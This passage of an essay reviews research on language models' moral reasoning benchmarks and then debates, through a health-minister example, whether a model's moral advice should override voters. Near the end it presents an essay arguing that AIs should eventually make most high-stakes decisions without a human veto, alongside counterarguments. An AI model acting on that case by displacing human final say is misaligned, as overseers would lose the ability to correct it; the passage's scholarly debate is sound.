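Results on competence have changed quickly, partly because the tests have changed. In their first experiment, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues took 12 scenarios from published datasets and had 590 people compare answers from six models with answers from non-philosophers. Every model's answers did at least as well as the human answers on all five skills tested. GPT-4o's lead at identifying what mattered was equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons. The human answers were stronger than typical ones because the researchers had selected the best of four to six for each scenario.

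Published scenarios make it easier for a model to pick out what matters, because their writers leave out most irrelevant details. For a second experiment, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues wrote new scenarios that buried the important details among irrelevant ones. Several models did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered in these scenarios. MINT Lab's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons. In both experiments raters decided which answer was better, so the results still measured the raters' approval.

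Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) used no raters in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They had eight newer models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios, then repeated the task after adding an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat. Software scored each pair of lists for similarity in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. The models averaged 0.80 to 0.86, although the number of features they listed often changed.

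The comparison point was low, an average similarity of 0.61 between a model's lists for unrelated scenarios. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues acknowledge that a model that listed "harm, fairness and honesty" every time would also get a perfect score, and write that this kind of test "cannot establish correctness". The results are good evidence that these models were not easily distracted, but weaker evidence that they had found the right features.

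In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reexamined MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models had scored only about 60–75% when they wrote ordinary answers. When Zhu and Lazar had three leading models write such lists instead, the lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. The models also listed points that the philosophers had left out, and these outnumbered the philosophers' points that the models missed by more than two to one.

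So the earlier scores probably understated what the models knew. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, covered 86.2%, which was higher than the score of one of the leading models. The task therefore barely separates strong models from weak ones, and a model can cover most of what philosophers mention by writing a long list, without showing good judgment about which points matter most. Zhu and Lazar say that without people doing the same analysis, nobody can tell whether 60% agreement with the philosophers is below, equal to or above human performance.

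They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points were more specific than the benchmark's own rules allowed. Rewriting those points raised the average score from 70.9% to 89.3%. GPT-5.4 proposed the new wording and was also one of the models scored, although every model gained by a similar amount. Such a large change from editing the answer key is a reason to be cautious about any single score.

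Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, concludes that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, which is the weakest of the usual meanings of "superhuman". He does not assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers, so his claim is about recognizing and understanding reasons. He also separates this skill from the disposition to act on it, which most of these tests do not measure.

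*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) examines the structure of models' judgments instead of comparing them with people's, and argues that AI agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) grades a model's justifications by whether they hold up under critical questions. An evaluator could also measure how often people agree with a model's conclusion after hearing its reasons, although a persuasive model could get people to agree with a bad conclusion.

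### Following a model against the majority

Suppose a health minister plans to introduce opt-out organ donation, which most voters support, and a model that did very well on all these tests advises against it. How much weight the minister should give the advice depends on what one concludes from the lack of a verdict.

An adviser that has the facts right and doesn't contradict itself is better in those respects than one that fails at both. Some people would still say that "superhuman" has no use here, and that seems right about the word, because it needs a measure on which one judge can beat another, and the two sides of a contested moral question accept no such measure. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for "artificial moral experts" assume that moral expertise is possible, which still needs examination. On this view, the minister should treat the advice like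 a thoughtful letter from a voter and change the plan only if the argument is convincing.

Others think the model could be a better judge even though nobody could show it. McGrath's argument suggests this, if there are moral facts. Readers of Amelung's chess analysis were in a similar position before the endgame tables confirmed it. The minister would have no good reason to reject the advice just because it is unpopular, or to follow it just because the model is capable, but the disagreement would still be a reason to look at the plan again.

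A more hopeful conclusion is that a model's success on checkable tasks is a reason to trust its moral judgment. Suppose a moral judgment is right only if the judge gets the facts right and weighs them correctly, and that the two kinds of mistake are independent. If people get the facts right in 80% of cases and the model in 95%, the model judges better overall as long as it weighs them correctly more than about 84% as often as people do (0.80 / 0.95). A model that is much better on facts could therefore judge better than people even if its values were somewhat worse.

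Nobody can measure how well either side weighs the facts in contested cases, so the minister should find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how to weigh them. If the model predicts that opt-out will reduce living donation, its record on factual questions is a reason to take the warning seriously, and researchers can check the prediction. If the model simply gives more weight to the consent of the dead than voters do, that record is little reason to defer to it.

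The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further. The guest essay, published by the research organization Forethought in June 2026, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that they should be AIs that revise their values after careful reflection. It sets conditions that developers should meet first:

- strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives
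- skill in philosophy, including a willingness to hold moral views that people don't
- openness to changing their values, so that they don't fix their current ones forever
- preferences that are stable unless there is a good reason to change them
- enough intelligence for the decisions they are given
- a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period of advising people on larger ones

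The argument for letting AI do more than advise is that people would reject the advice they most need. If Evan Williams is right that our society is probably making serious moral mistakes, the mistakes that remain after people hear the advice will tend to be the ones they are least willing to correct. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting an amateur overrule the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion.

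The point about resistance is strong, because a veto lets people keep the errors they are attached to. But the comparison with Carlsen assumes what is in dispute. People know Carlsen is better than an amateur because he wins games. To test philosophical skill, the essay suggests surveying philosophers and building benchmarks, which would measure approval or agreement. Running a company well would show a different kind of competence.

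Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics seems harder to verify than many other fields, leaves the full answer to a later essay, and expects that even an improved version of Claude would decide better than people do. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests requiring the leading companies' AIs to agree before governments hand over power. That would make it harder for one company to impose its values, but AIs with similar training could make the same mistake. The minister would consult the model but make the decision until the conditions were met, and would then follow the model even if voters disagreed.

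The opposite conclusion is that people should keep the final say because they could not detect the model's moral errors. If a program misreads scans, later diagnoses will reveal the errors and hospitals can stop using it. A model's moral bias might never show up in its results, and if many governments relied on the same model, they would all make the same mistake. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early system, MedEthEx, that learned from one medical ethicist's judgments and could not learn from two who disagreed. Whoever chose the ethicist took a side, and users could not have told from the system's advice whether that side was right.

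Human moral errors are just as hard to detect, so this argument can't show that people judge better. The best support for it is that voters who keep the power to decide can reverse a decision, while a handover might be permanent. Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this and says that an early handover should be reversible. A minister who took this view could publish the model's objection and give voters time to consider it. If they still wanted opt-out, the minister would introduce it, while accepting that the model might have been right.
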